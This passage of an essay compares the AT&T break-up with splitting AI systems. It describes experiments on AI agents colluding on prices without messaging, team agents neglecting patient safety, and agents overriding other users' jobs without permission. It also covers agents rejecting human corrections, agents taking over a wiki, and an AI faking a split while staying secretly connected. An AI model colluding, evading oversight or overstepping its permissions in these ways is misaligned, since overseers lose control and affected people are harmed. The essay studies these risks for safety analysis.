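In 1996 a new law let the Baby Bells merge. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech. In 2005 it bought its former parent, AT&T, and took the AT&T name. Vanek-Smith (2007), in *Bouncing Baby Bells*, reported that officials had approved the new AT&T's $85 billion purchase of BellSouth, almost exactly 23 years after the break-up. Two other Baby Bells were by then part of Verizon and the last was part of Qwest, so three companies now owned the original seven. Pagliery and Aratari trace these mergers in *AT&T’s complicated merger history*.

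The mergers have continued. AT&T's *America's Best and Largest Network Just Got Larger* (2026) announced that the company had bought most of the consumer fibre business of Lumen, Qwest's successor. The deal brought AT&T more than a million subscribers, while Lumen kept its old copper telephone network.

A split can do lasting good even if the parts later rejoin, so these mergers don't mean the break-up failed. Watzinger and Schnitzer's estimate covers the years up to 1990, before any of the mergers, and the inventions from those years didn't disappear when the companies merged. The mergers also didn't restore the old monopoly, since Verizon is still a separate competitor and AT&T no longer makes its own telephone equipment.

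The parts of a split AI system could rejoin much faster than telephone companies. If their software were still compatible, they could pool their processors and accept a single coordinator again within hours. They would always have a reason to, because sharing processors is cheaper. Reunion would be harder if their goals had drifted apart, since each part would have to trust the other's. Anyone who wanted to keep them separate would probably have to put them under different owners and watch for secret agreements between them.

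The parts might also stay separate in law but stop competing. Anthropic's selling agents stopped competing even when they couldn't message each other privately, by watching a public list of prices. Each group had three to eight agents, which were all told to maximise their own profit and all paid a wholesale price of 10. When they could exchange messages, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

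Sellers don't need to talk for this to work. Suppose three sellers buy at 10, all charge 15, and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 50 a round. A seller that charged a penny less would attract all 30 customers and earn almost 150 that round, but the others would see its price on the public list. If they then cut their prices to 10, nobody would earn anything afterwards. The undercutting seller would have gained about 100 but would lose 50 in every later round, so it would be worse off after three more rounds. With eight sellers, this would take about eight more rounds.

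This makes collusion between AI systems difficult to prevent, because antitrust law mostly targets agreements, and these agents didn't need one. Remedies for other problems could also make collusion easier. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, to stop them from flooding a shared job queue as they did in another of its experiments, but such a forum would also make it easier for them to agree on prices.

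The game is probably a good guide to how copies of one system would behave if they sold the same service, but a worse guide to how parts that do different work would behave. If one part writes software and another designs proteins, they have no common price to match.

### Do separate agents serve people worse?

One concern for AI users is whether separate systems would get in each other's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single agent served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

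| Setting | What users had to share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | A budget for running AI jobs overnight | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | One or two machines for testing code | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84% | 71% |

For the lab and the software release, the scores are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

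The reasons varied. In the lab, many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, though the group usually scored higher when this happened. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the final order had almost always received the user's request but often ordered before reading it.

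Paliskara and colleagues found ways to close many of these gaps. When they added a lead agent to the lab and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%, but the single agent might also have improved with clearer instructions, so this doesn't prove separate agents are better. In the meal and travel tasks, a program that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, while rerunning them without the program fixed 46%.

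These agents were more independent than those in most teams, because each served a different user and none had authority over the others. But they all shared one pool of processors, which a real split would divide. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning about incomplete splits, in which the parts have separate goals but still depend on the same processors. It also measured the group's performance, not whether its agents were misaligned.

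### Do teams of AI agents act less safely?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked at safety more directly in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Using five Claude models, they compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

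The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient. The agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard for good behaviour.

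Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave on another.

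Much of the gap in the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Programmers in the team often checked only their own piece. Some noticed that the finished program would miss sick patients but left it alone because it wasn't their job. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4, and was no longer statistically significant, once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, this explanation worked consistently for only one model.

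Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably reduce diffusion of responsibility. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anybody's work. A split would remove that kind of authority. The team in the experiment had one manager and one goal, so it doesn't show what independent parts would do. But independent parts could refuse to give any agent that much power, which would make the problem harder to fix.

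Giving one agent authority over all the others would be dangerous if that agent were misaligned. It helped in the experiment because the developer had already trained the models to behave well, so the agent in charge could mostly be trusted. People who couldn't trust an AI system might prefer that no single agent could change everything.

### Can rival systems keep one another in check?

Splitting a misaligned system doesn't make either part aligned. It might still help if the parts had reasons to expose or resist each other. Whether it helps depends on how different their goals are and what kind of harm people are trying to prevent.

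Suppose two systems each have an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. As with the two businesses in the earlier example, there is a 4% chance that both go wrong, which matters for harmful plans that need both systems, such as hiding a fault from an inspector who questions each of them. There is a 36% chance that at least one goes wrong, which is the relevant figure when a single system is strong enough to carry out the plan alone, such as an attack on a power grid. Copies that a split has just created are probably either both misaligned or both aligned, so the chance that both are misaligned and the chance that at least one is would stay at the original system's 20%.

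The AI Village suggests that AI agents are not yet good at checking one another. In one game, some agents had the secret task of sneaking a reference to an egg into a shared program. An agent running on a DeepSeek model mistook uneven spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. On another occasion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced records that proved the admission, but by the end of the day the group had begun to doubt them.

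Agents can also side with each other against people. Kozobarich describes how the Village's agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, they took the correction as an attempt to deceive them and trusted their shared memory instead. A person correcting a single agent wouldn't have to overcome that kind of consensus. Paliskara and colleagues mention a real incident in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a public wiki while working towards a shared goal.

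Millidge (2026) warns in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that competition could also gradually erode AI systems' values. A system that spent compute on checking whether its actions were safe might lose customers or resources to one that didn't. Millidge still expects that coalitions of AIs could stop any one of them from dominating, and that people would have more chances to learn from mistakes.

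People can order a split only while they still control the system. AT&T obeyed because a court could punish it and it had no way to move its telephone lines out of reach. A capable AI that didn't want to split might pretend to, while keeping its parts secretly connected. If people had enough control over its hardware to prevent this, they could probably also retrain the system or switch it off. A forced split would then make most sense for a system they wanted to keep using but didn't want one operator or coordinator to control.
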